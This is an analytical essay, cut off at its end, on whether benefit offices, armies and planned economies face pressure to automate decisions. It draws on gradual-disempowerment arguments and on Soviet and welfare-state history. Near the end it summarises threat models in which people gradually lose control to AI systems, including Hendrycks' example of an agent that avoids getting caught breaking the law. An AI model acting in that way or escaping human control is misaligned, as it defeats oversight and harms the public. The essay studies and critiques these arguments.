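# Do institutions outside the market also face pressure to remove humans from decisions?

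## The question and the terms it needs

An institution automates a decision when it gives a machine a choice that a person used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, what a factory should produce or when to fire a weapon. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often attribute the spread of such automation to market competition, arguing that firms that keep slow, costly people in their decisions lose business to firms that do not. Benefit offices, armies and ministries also make many decisions, but none of them shuts down because a competitor works more cheaply. Do the people who run them also face pressure to remove humans, and if so, from where? A government can protect human judgement by keeping a decision in public hands if the pressure comes only from markets, but public ownership protects it much less if the pressure has other sources.

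### Where a person can stand in a decision

A *decision loop* is the repeated sequence of gathering information, choosing, acting and correcting. When someone who has lost a job claims unemployment benefit, for example, the benefit office gathers facts about earnings and savings, decides, pays or refuses, and corrects the result if the claimant appeals or finds work. An official is *in the loop* if no money moves until the official approves the award, *on the loop* if software issues the awards while the official watches and can stop one, and *out of the loop* if nobody in the office has a part in the case once the system is running.

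Some benefit decisions already happen with no official involved. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, automatically awards a follow-on subsidy when an unemployed person's basic allowance runs out and the claimant meets the criteria. It also cancels benefits automatically when a register records a death. Kela automates only cases with indisputable facts and does not use machine learning to decide them. For some student aid, it sends out a proposed decision that becomes final unless the student asks for an official to review it.

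Under Finnish law, a decision is automated if no natural person reviews and approves it before it concludes the matter, according to Job Market Finland, the state's employment portal. An authority may automate a decision even in a case that calls for judgement, provided an official has already assessed the facts that require it. A decision can therefore count as automated even when an official has assessed some of the facts behind it.

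Cases like this lead some lawyers to distrust these terms. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using them, because a person's position depends on which process counts as the loop. The driver of a car with adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for how much a person must contribute. They are less ambiguous once one specifies which decision is meant. For benefits, the natural choice is the decision on a single claim. People who write the rules or hear appeals are outside that loop, however much they matter to the system as a whole.

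The objection about a minimum is harder to answer. DiNapoli cites Human Rights Watch (2013) for the definitions of the three positions. That report noted that US policy used "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with a human on the loop as well as for those with none. It counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Supervision is sometimes this limited in offices too. A person has only *nominal control* when they formally approve decisions but lack the time, information or authority to change them.

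From 2014, for example, Polish job centres used software that scored unemployed people on 24 data points and sorted them into three groups, each with access to different help. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Widespread agreement with the scores is an unlikely explanation for the low rate, because 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work in an official evaluation. Some offices, however, treated the score as one part of a broader assessment.

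Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has turned the distinction into a test. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person reviews the decision while it can still be changed, weighs the relevant data, and has the authority to reach a different result. Spot checks do not suffice, because some cases go through unreviewed, and neither does designing the system. In one of the ICO's examples of a solely automated decision, a system uses a claimant's profile to work out whether to pay a benefit and how much. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the same standard to employers' hiring tools, so rubber-stamping is a recognised problem in private firms as well as public offices.

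People at the top of an institution can also lose control over decisions. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, draws on the history of imperial China to describe rulers who remain formally sovereign but lose actual control to the administration that stands between them and events. Niu worries that AI advice can make failures less visible, and so harder to contest politically, without making them rarer.

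### What counts as a non-market institution

A non-market institution depends on taxes, orders or a plan, and does not close when a competitor does the same work more cheaply. Examples include a benefit office, an army and a Soviet planning ministry. Other bodies are harder to classify, and a useful test for them is whether they would have to close if they kept their people and their costs stayed high.

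A state-owned firm sells to customers, but the government may cover its losses. For this question, it belongs with private firms if the government would let it fail and with ministries if the treasury always covers its losses.

A service that is contracted out is only partly outside the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* describes US agencies that leave much of their work to contractors, grant recipients and nonprofits. The agency survives high costs, but its contractor may lose the next contract to a cheaper bidder. Conversely, Ilmarinen's *Automated decision-making* describes how a Finnish pension company decides pensions under the same administrative procedure law that binds public authorities.

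An agency with a savings target remains a non-market institution, because the demand comes from a superior and no customer can leave. The demand may still be harsh. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the Trump administration has, since 2025, sought to eliminate agencies, shed employees and centralise processes, with efficiency as the stated aim. Public bodies can therefore shrink or disappear, as firms can, but a politician chooses which agency to cut and may not choose the one that was slowest to automate.

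### Where the question comes from

The question comes from a debate about whether people could lose control of their societies to AI even if no AI system tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could. The paper starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people for labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

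The economy depends on people as workers and consumers. About 70% of US gross domestic product is consumer spending and about 60% goes to pay for labour, so most economic activity consists of people producing things for other people. States also depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. A government has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant political rights if it needs motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people who might refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

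Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can give their citizens less attention. They expect AI to push other states the same way. If taxes come from the profits of AI systems and machines do the policing, citizens lose the leverage they had from being needed. Losses in one area then spread to others, as when companies enriched by automation lobby for laws that favour more of it. The rentier comparison is evidence about what happens once a state no longer needs its people, but it provides little evidence about whether governments will choose to stop needing them.

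On that point Kulveit and colleagues treat firms and states differently. For firms they rely chiefly on competition. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind companies that cede control to faster and better systems, perhaps until it cannot compete at all. Other incentives add to this. Firms can copy software for the price of computing power, whereas experts take years to train; wages carry taxes and safety rules that software escapes; and companies stop training people for tasks they expect to automate soon. For states the paper lists three incentives:

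- Geopolitical competition. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to countries that give AI systems more power.
- Administrative efficiency. AI systems can work around the clock, apply policy more consistently than officials do, and in the long run may cost less.
- Enhanced control. AI systems, if their masters do control them, build no independent power base, take no bribes and do not challenge orders out of conviction.

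Of geopolitical competition, efficiency and control, only the first is a form of competition. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues also claim more broadly that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to people who do not. A firm that resists loses customers and investors, and one can at least imagine a country in an arms race giving way too. But a benefit office that keeps its caseworkers has no rival that could take over its claimants. Efficiency and control still give its superiors a motive to automate, but they may go decades without doing so.

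Summaries of the argument tend not to separate institutions in the market from those outside it. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the handover of control to "competitive pressures" and lists corporations, governments and other institutions together. It also reports great uncertainty about how likely such scenarios are, and mentions that advanced AI might itself help people avoid them.

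### Losing the job, losing the influence

*Displacement* is the removal of people from a task or decision they used to handle. *Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect displacement to lead to disempowerment, but either can occur alone. When Kela's software adjusts benefit rates as the law requires, it displaces clerks from a calculation, but parliament still sets the law. The Polish clerk who approved scores without time to examine them kept the task but lost much of the influence over the outcome.

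*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties disempowerment to whether people can still change the objectives, rules and distribution of authority under which a system operates. People often delegate decisions without giving up this ability. A minister who never reads benefit files can still have the rules rewritten, provided someone in the ministry understands the system well enough to do it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests could even increase people's effective control.

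Accounts differ on how people's loss of work might turn into a loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who no longer do the work become less central to a system and so less able to steer it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which workers without AI lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win on efficiency but their output reflects human values less faithfully, people could lose influence while still filling every position, and a headcount would not reveal the loss.

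Disempowerment also comes in degrees. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people stay prosperous and keep their elections but have less and less say in what happens, and absolute when they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Most of the disempowerment that a benefit office or a ministry could cause by automating is relative.

Pressure to automate also needs to be distinguished from its outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) does not separate the two when it predicts that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and perhaps cheaper. Leaders may want this and still be prevented by law, soldiers or allies. In Poland, the labour ministry wanted more standardised decisions and introduced a scoring system. Campaigners then obtained the scoring rules, the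 state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have defined the data it used. The government decided to scrap it by December 2019, so the pressure to automate did not prevail in the end. An institution can also automate under little pressure, because a tool happens to be cheap or fashionable, so the number of automated systems is a poor measure of pressure.

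### Telling the sources of pressure apart

*Selection pressure* shrinks or eliminates those that fail to adapt, regardless of what they want. Market competition exerts it on firms, and *interstate rivalry*, meaning military, economic or diplomatic competition between governments, might exert it on states. *Internal pressure* comes from an institution's own superiors, budgets, workloads or rules, and can exist without a rival. Four kinds of institution face different combinations of these pressures.

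| Institution | Market competition | Interstate rivalry | Internal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Strong; it can go bankrupt | Weak, mainly through state contracts and subsidies | Present; owners and managers want lower costs |
| Welfare agency | Absent, except among its contractors | Weak and indirect | Strong; caseloads, budgets, demands for uniform decisions |
| Army | Absent, except among its suppliers | Strong; it can lose a war | Present; personnel costs, concern for obedience |
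| Soviet planning | Absent at home | Strong; the Cold War | Strong; planners' workload, control over factories |

If markets create the pressure, private firms should go furthest in removing people from decisions. Public bodies should lag, except where they contract work out, and Soviet planners should have felt little need to automate. If rivalry between states creates the same pressure, armies and programmes tied to national strength should automate even without a market, with welfare offices well behind. That pressure should weaken when a threat recedes or rivals agree on limits. If those in charge want fewer human decision-makers regardless of markets or rivalry, welfare agencies should automate even when threats are low and in countries with no serious rival. Where those in charge distrust how officials use *discretion*, the freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case, they should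 remove it first.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and Kulveit and colleagues combine all of them. Soviet planning is a good test of the market explanation, but it is hard to separate fear of the United States from the planners' own wish for control. Of these cases, the welfare agency comes closest to isolating internal pressure.

Even there, two other influences can arise. One is pressure from vendors. A welfare agency has no competitors, but the companies that sell it software do, which gives them a strong reason to persuade the agency that it needs their products. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for US federal agencies, and GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply them with ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. FedScoop later reported prices between $0.47 and $1 per agency under deals that also covered Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The next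 agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect in October 2026, offers a 50% discount for 27 months and charges by use. At about a dollar per agency, competition among sellers for a large customer explains adoption better than tight budgets do. Giving a caseworker a chatbot does not remove the caseworker, but it can make a later removal easier.

The other is international rivalry as a motive for domestic programmes. When GSA announced the one-dollar deal, its acting head, Michael Rigas, called effective government use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader" (Government Executive, 2025). *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) likewise treats bureaucracy as a neglected asset in the race between states to develop AI. On this reasoning, even a pensions office plays a part in a contest with foreign powers. Such statements are weak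 evidence of motive, though, because officials can invoke a rival to win support for a programme they want for its savings. Better evidence comes from systems that an agency built before vendors approached it, or from automation that no foreign government would notice, such as the yearly adjustment of a Finnish benefit.

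## The view that market competition drives automation and public bodies resist it

The simplest account of automation is that firms remove people from decisions because firms that refuse lose business, while public bodies keep their staff because they have no such losses to fear. Several writers on AI hold the first part of this view, and much of the second part comes from economists who studied central planning and bureaucracy.

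### The profit motive as the source of danger

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has made the best-known case that the danger of AI is really a danger of capitalism. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed a thought experiment in which an AI built to pick strawberries pursues that goal at any cost to humanity. He replied that such a machine does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. In his view, executives who fear superintelligence are imagining their own way of doing business. In a talk the same month, the novelist Charles Stross similarly described corporations as slow AIs.

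Chiang returned to the subject in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* His doomsday scenario there is "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class" in pursuit of shareholder value. He rejects the hope that responsible developers could prevent this by building AI that refuses harmful requests. In a passage reproduced in Vumetric's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he compares such developers to someone who founds a consulting firm that offers only pro-social advice. He argues that large companies will instead hire McKinsey, the management consultancy, because its advice does more for shareholder value, and that most companies will likewise prefer an AI that doesn't refuse harmful requests. On this argument, a developer's good intentions make little difference if customers can buy from someone else.

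Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a sharp reply to the 2017 essay, objects that a likeness between corporations and a feared machine does not show that the machine is impossible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from the existence of stars that there will never be fusion power. The objection succeeds against the suggestion that fear of superintelligence is only projection. It does not affect the 2023 argument, which concerns what companies will buy and does not depend on what their executives fear.

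Part of Chiang's argument fits poorly with the claim that markets are the source of pressure to automate. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes him asking how to keep AI from serving as "capital's willing executioners", a phrase first used of McKinsey. Chiang argues that consultants let managers carry out unpopular measures while claiming to follow expert advice, and that companies already use "the algorithm" the same way. A minister who wants to cut benefits has just as much reason to shift blame this way.

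### A worked example

Suppose two firms process claims for insurance companies, each handling 1,000 claims a month and charging 11 per claim. The first employs people to decide the claims, which costs 10 per decision. The second uses software, which costs 6. The second firm can cut its price to 9 and still earn 3 per claim. If the first firm keeps its price at 11, it loses its customers. If it matches the price of 9, it loses 1 per claim, or 1,000 a month, and savings of 12,000 will run out in a year. The firm then closes, even if its owners sincerely believe in human judgement.

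A benefit office with a yearly budget of 10,000 might decide 1,000 claims a year, at a cost of 10 each. Software could do the work for 6,000. But claimants cannot take their claims elsewhere, and the office will receive another 10,000 next year whether or not it automates. If it does automate, the treasury may well take back the 4,000 it saved, so the head of the office will have gone through a difficult reorganisation for nothing.

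The example assumes that 6 is the full cost of an automated decision. If each one also led, on average, to 5 in refunds and legal fees, the true cost would be 11 and competition would favour the firm that kept its people. This holds only if the firm pays for its mistakes. Here the customers are insurance companies, and a policyholder whose claim the software wrongly rejects may bear the loss instead of the firm. Firms can also resist automation if they have no close rivals, or if their customers will pay extra to deal with a person. Competitive pressure to automate is therefore strongest where buyers choose on price and the harm from bad decisions falls on someone else.

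### Soft budgets and surplus workers

Centrally planned economies provide the most evidence on what organisations do when they cannot go bankrupt. The economist János Kornai, who worked in Hungary for most of the communist period, gave the standard explanation of their behaviour. Friedrich Hayek had argued in the 1930s that planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed in one place. Skidelsky (2007) explains in *Winning a Gamble with Communism* that Kornai instead stressed that planning could not provide the right incentives.

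He introduced the term *soft budget constraint* for this problem in the 1970s. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income or close. The constraint is soft if its managers expect somebody to rescue them from losses, for instance through a subsidy, a tax concession or a loan that nobody will collect. The expectation matters more than the rescue because managers can plan around a bailout they count on, whereas a single surprise bailout does little to change their behaviour.

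This predicts *labour hoarding*, the practice of keeping more workers than the work normally requires. A Soviet factory might need 85 workers in an ordinary week and 100 in the last week of the month, when late deliveries arrive and everyone rushes to meet the plan. The director's career depends on meeting it, so the 15 spare workers are useful insurance, and the state pays their wages. Dismissing them would save money that the director cannot keep, and might prompt the planners to raise the factory's target for the following year.

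New technology looks unattractive for the same reasons. Installing a machine interrupts production now for gains later, and the planners may absorb those gains by setting a higher target. A capitalist firm faces the same interruption, but a competitor may install the machine first. Kornai later argued, in *Innovation and Dynamism*, that capitalism had produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that socialism had produced new military products at most. The military exception is hard to explain with a theory based on budgets alone, since Soviet arms makers did not face bankruptcy either.

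Other economists think that Kornai mistook a symptom for the cause. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism*, published in *Public Choice*, returns to the problem of knowledge and treats soft budgets as a consequence of making decisions without a market. A government can fix an incentive problem by refusing to rescue anyone, but if the problem is knowledge, a ministry that wants to remove surplus staff may be unable to tell which staff are surplus.

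### What it took to shed workers at Shchekino

The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, instructed the state labour committee to find a way of raising production with fewer employees. The committee chose a large integrated chemical works that made fertiliser at Shchekino, about 200 kilometres south of Moscow, where the government changed the incentives in 1967 and recorded the result.

In a typical Soviet factory, the *wage fund*, the sum that planners allotted for pay, rose and fell with the number of workers, so a director who dismissed someone also lost that person's wages. At Shchekino, the planners fixed the fund at its 1967 level from 1968 to 1970. According to a research report by Nealy, this allowed managers to dismiss, reassign or retrain redundant workers and still keep the entire fund. They used part of the surplus to reward employees who took on additional duties. The average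 bonus was about 15 roubles, and bonuses were generally 10% to 20% of a worker's base pay.

According to the combine's director, Petr Sharov, 1,039 of its 6,800 workers (about 15%) had lost their posts within four years, and labour productivity had risen by 226%. Sharov may have had reason to present the results favourably, since the experiment made him a Hero of Socialist Labour. Management and the factory's trade union had to find new work for everyone they released, and 501 people moved into vacant jobs at the same combine.

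Most of the savings came from having one person do two jobs. Electricians in the water supply shop also worked as drivers, and workers in the methanol shop learned to watch several control panels, which freed eight people. Machines played a larger part after 1970. New equipment cut the staff of one shop from 120 to 60. The combine also installed a computerised management system that sent readings from its formalin plant to a computer centre in Moscow, which returned instructions for technical corrections. Workers at Shchekino still made the final decisions and adjusted the equipment. Some Soviet cyberneticians hoped to link such systems into a national network, but nobody built it.

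The Communist Party's Central Committee recommended the method to the rest of the economy in October 1969, in a decree that *Pravda* printed under the title "More Production, Fewer Workers". By November 1975 more than 400 enterprises had released over 47,000 workers. By 1978, 9,600 enterprises and associations with 15.5 million workers were using some version of the method. That year they released over 180,000 people, or about 1.2% of their workforce, which was less than a third of the average rate at Sharov's combine.

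Arnot (1988), in *The Shchekino Experiment and the Logic of Soviet Planning*, writes that the leadership thought the Shchekino method was spreading too slowly and tried to revive it, chiefly by revising the regulations. It evidently thought the obstacle was administrative. Official counts may understate the spread, because many factories adopted parts of the method without using its name. In 1977 the party committee in the Tula region, where Shchekino lies, complained that the method had essentially stopped spreading, even though several local enterprises were choosing on their own to reward work done with fewer people.

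The experiment supports the market view in that the state had to offer inducements for staff cuts that a capitalist owner would have wanted anyway. It granted a special exemption from the wage rules, promised that the money would stay in the factory for three years and paid the remaining workers to cooperate. Directors who had none of these inducements mostly kept their workers. But the experiment also shows that a state with no domestic competitor still pressed its factories to use fewer people. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for this, including a labour shortage that was acute around Tula, though central planning lacked a way to make factories comply.

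The evidence from Shchekino concerns fitters and machine operators more than people who decide cases, so it bears only indirectly on whether humans are removed from decisions. It does show how managers treat jobs in general when cutting them brings no benefit.

### Robots by plan

The Soviet state also promoted automation without market competition. Jurevich's *Industrial Robots in the USSR* (1979) describes a state five-year plan to develop, produce and use robots across the main branches of industry. The plan aimed to spare people dangerous or boring work and use labour more efficiently. According to Gateway to Russia's *What were the first Soviet robots like?*, the country had 6,000 industrial robots by 1980, more than a fifth of the world's total. This comparison may overstate the Soviet share, because Jurevich uses "industrial robots" and "automatic manipulators" as synonyms, while American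 analysts counted only reprogrammable machines as robots and excluded manipulators that could only repeat a few preset motions.

The Soviet Union found it easier to produce robots to meet a target than to get factories to use them. In *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry*, Cooper (1984) found the programme impressive in scale and pace, and economic and social conditions favourable in many respects, but reported many problems in adopting robots and using them effectively. The party newspaper *Pravda* complained that factories left new equipment uninstalled even when the state offered it to them, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Robotophobia hits Russia*. It said other factories switched off many functions of their electronically controlled machines and had the same number of staff work the mechanical parts by hand.

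Kornai's theory can explain directors' resistance to automation without the psychosis that *Pravda* diagnosed and named "robotophobia". A director who let a machine replace workers would lose the money for their wages and their help at the end of the month. By installing the machine and switching half of it off, the director could keep both and still report a modern factory.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reached a similar conclusion about Soviet technology in general. Its *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) describes spurts of growth towards a predetermined target, often with Western technology, followed by stagnation. CIA analysts also compared how managers in the two countries spent their time. American managers spent much of the day finding out what customers wanted and what technology could offer. Soviet managers mainly tried to secure equipment, materials and labour, and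 saw little need to consult customers because the system protected suppliers from dissatisfied buyers. Enterprises that wanted to try something new often had their requests blocked because the authorised plan did not include them. This complicates the picture of managers who clung to their workers, since some would have innovated if the planners had let them.

The CIA was assessing an adversary, and its report on Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms appeared before they had gone far. But its description agrees with what *Pravda* told Soviet readers, though the CIA and the newspaper had opposite reasons to distort the facts.

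### Do officials want large staffs?

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the American economist William Niskanen offered a theory of why Western government departments, which do not have production plans, might protect posts. He proposed that the things officials value, such as salary, reputation, power and patronage, mostly grow with their bureau's budget. The bureau negotiates with a sponsor, typically a legislature, which knows what the service is worth to it but not what it costs to provide. The bureau can therefore ask for the largest budget the sponsor will accept, provided the money covers its costs.

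Suppose an inspectorate's sponsor values the first inspection at almost 20 and each further one at 0.02 less than the one before. The total value of *Q* inspections is then roughly 20*Q* − 0.01*Q*². If each inspection costs 10, the sponsor does best with 500, where one more is worth just what it costs. An inspectorate that maximises its budget continues until total value equals total cost, at 1,000 inspections and a budget of 10,000. This is twice the best number for the sponsor, and the loss on the second 500 inspections cancels the net benefit of the first 500.

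Niskanen's theory supports the market view when a public body's budget cannot grow. For example, an inspectorate's sponsor may see no value in more than 1,000 inspections and be willing to pay at most 10,000 for them. If software cuts the cost of an inspection from 10 to 6, the work costs 6,000, and the inspectorate has a strong reason to hide the remaining 4,000 or spend it on posts it does not need.

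The same model gives the opposite result with a different starting point. If each inspection had cost 14 at first, the inspectorate could have justified only 600 inspections and a budget of 8,400. Cutting the cost to 10 would raise its budget to 10,000. A bureau gains from automation if it cannot yet do all the work its sponsor wants, and gains from concealing savings only if it already can. An office with a long queue of undecided claims looks more like the first case.

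The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed the assumption that senior officials want large budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he pointed out that most of a department's money never benefits the people who run it. He distinguished the core budget, which pays for the department's own staff and running costs, from the money it passes on to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies. A pensions ministry can double its spending by raising pensions without its senior officials gaining anything. Fighting for a larger budget also takes effort, and colleagues who made none share in any gains.

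Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. They would rather advise on policy in a small, collegial office close to ministers than run a large organisation full of routine cases, staff disputes and public complaints. They therefore try to reorganise their bureaus, contract work out or move it to separate agencies, a strategy he called *bureau-shaping*. British governments began moving routine work into executive agencies in 1988, and by the late 1990s most civil servants worked in them. The change fits Dunleavy's theory, although ministers had wanted it too, and most of the staff concerned kept their jobs in the new agencies.

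If Dunleavy is right, senior officials will readily give up clerks who decide individual claims but defend the jobs of people who advise ministers. Moving the clerks' work to software suits these officials even better than moving it to an agency, since software has no staff to manage. Clerks and their unions may still resist, but they do not usually decide what the department buys. The theory removes one of the main reasons to expect public bodies to keep people in routine decisions, and it does not rely on competition.

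### Whether public bodies lag behind firms

The market view implies that firms should adopt AI sooner than public bodies of similar size. This is hard to check with official statistics because the main business surveys exclude public administration. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20.0% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Among enterprises with at least 250 employees, the 2025 share was about 55%. In one of the clearest surveys of public bodies, Britain's National Audit Office questioned 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes.

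The 37% and 55% figures are two years apart, and AI use grew rapidly in between, so the difference may not mean that government lags. In 2023 about 30% of large enterprises in the European Union used AI, so British government bodies, at 37%, were slightly ahead of them, if anything. The countries and the questions asked differ too much to support a ranking, but the figures give reason to doubt that government is simply slow.

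The number of AI uses at 11 US federal agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. None of these agencies had a competitor that threatened to take over its work.

Even a well-measured lag in public bodies' adoption of AI would not show that a lack of competition caused it. Public bodies may adopt AI late because nobody can put them out of business, but slow procurement, old computer systems and legal safeguards that firms do not have to meet could also delay them. Adoption is also a poor measure of whether people still make the decisions. A ministry where officials draft letters with a chatbot counts as a user of AI, although officials still decide everything. Kela's automatic benefit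 awards involve no official, but they use no machine learning and so might not count as AI adoption.

### Incentives without elimination

The main objection to the market view is that an institution can have good reasons to automate even if refusing would not threaten its survival. The benefit office described earlier has a budget of 10,000 and spends 10 on each decision, so it can decide 1,000 claims. If a recession raises the number of claims from 1,000 to 1,500 and the budget stays the same, 500 people will be left waiting. Software that costs 6 per decision would clear all 1,500 claims for 9,000. The office still has no rival and is in no danger of closing, but its head is under pressure from a minister to clear the queue, and the office can afford the software that would do it.

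Defenders of the market view can answer that such an incentive is easier to resist than competition. The office could ask for more money or let people wait, and many offices do. Soviet directors ignored the Central Committee's wishes for years and kept their surplus workers without losing their own jobs. A firm usually can't ignore a cheaper competitor for that long. This difference is real, but it concerns how reliably and how quickly institutions give in. Superiors can also narrow it, as the planners did at Shchekino when they let the factory keep the wages it saved.

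The absence of competition can also favour automation. A firm whose software makes bad decisions may lose customers and have to bring people back. Claimants at a benefit office cannot take their claims elsewhere, so the office can keep a bad system as easily as it could have kept its clerks. Poland, for example, stopped scoring unemployed people after a court ruling, not because of competition.

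## The view that rivalry between states exerts the same pressure

Rivalry between states could explain why Kornai made an exception for weapons in his verdict on socialist innovation, because the government that paid Soviet arms makers could lose a war. Several writers on AI hold that competition of any kind, not only in markets, pushes people out of decisions. On this view, an army that keeps people in charge risks losing to another country, just as a firm that does so risks losing to a competitor.

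### From competing firms to competing countries

Kulveit and colleagues expect that the first governments to use AI in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy will gain an advantage, which would reward early and aggressive adoption. Their argument applies to some civilian ministries as well as armies, because it includes economic planning.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy arose from rivalry between nations, because schooling and political rights made countries stronger militarily and economically. If he is right, rivalry has pushed Western governments to rely on more people for two or three centuries, and will push them to rely on fewer once AI can do the producing and the fighting. The historical claim is debatable. Rivalry explains mass schooling and conscription better than it explains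 voting rights, since Prussia and the Soviet Union schooled and conscripted their populations without giving them much political power.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that geopolitics strengthens other motives for replacing workers. An institution that already wants to cut staff finds it easier to do so if its leaders can portray delay as weakness in a contest with a foreign power. Such talk is common in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and replies that at most one party could win, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. The modest claim is more believable for a benefit office, since no country gains an advantage over another by processing housing claims faster.

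All these arguments assume that the machines keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stalled while people were still better at part of the work, a state that had removed them would be weaker than rivals that had kept them.

### Selection among machines

The most general version of the view comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

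- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He expects this process to favour systems that take over human roles and have few moral constraints. For example, an AI agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better.

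Hendrycks also describes how institutions would gradually remove people from decisions. Overseers check a system's output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, the institution drops the checks to save time, then gives the system vaguer goals and more authority. Hendrycks attributes this to competition, "be it economic or national", in which companies and countries that resist lose out to those that do not.

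In this argument, the competing individuals are AI systems. A system loses when people stop copying it, even if the institution that used it survives. The argument can therefore apply to institutions that never close. For example, a benefit office that replaces one vendor's software with another's takes part in selection among products. This selection explains which software the office uses, but the office could still have an official check every result. Lewontin's conditions do not establish the separate claim that countries lose out if they resist.

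Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks draws extreme conclusions from a series of verbal arguments, even though biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. Without a model, it is hard to tell how strong the pressure is or what would offset it. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

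### How a lead becomes dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes how people could gradually lose control to AI without anyone deciding to give it up. In its scenario, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks and go on to supervise departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of work, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Governments cannot withdraw AI from their armed forces either, because a force without it would lose to one that used it.

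This shows at most that an army needs AI, not that it must remove the people who approve what the AI proposes, since an army with both might be almost as strong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that AI speeds up fighting and leaves people too little time to make informed decisions, so commanders hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up the fighting again. This is a good reason to remove human approval where seconds matter, as in shooting down a missile. It is a much weaker reason when launching an offensive, which takes weeks to prepare and would lose little from another hour of human review.

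Both works also argue that rivalry makes leaders tolerate risks they would otherwise reject. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of military leaders who believe that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, possibly leading to extinction, but that refraining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. The paper suggests that rational leaders might accept the 10% risk. If the weapons removed all danger of defeat, accepting it would make sense for a leader who thought extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. If the chance of losing the war were 20%, extinction would have to be less than twice as bad. The example therefore depends heavily on leaders being almost certain of defeat. If the rival reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither has gained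 an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude with that of the physicist Arthur Compton during the development of the atomic bomb. Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control.

### A game between two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when rivalry would lead states to remove human checks. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a human check on their military AI. The check makes a state's forces slower but safer. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

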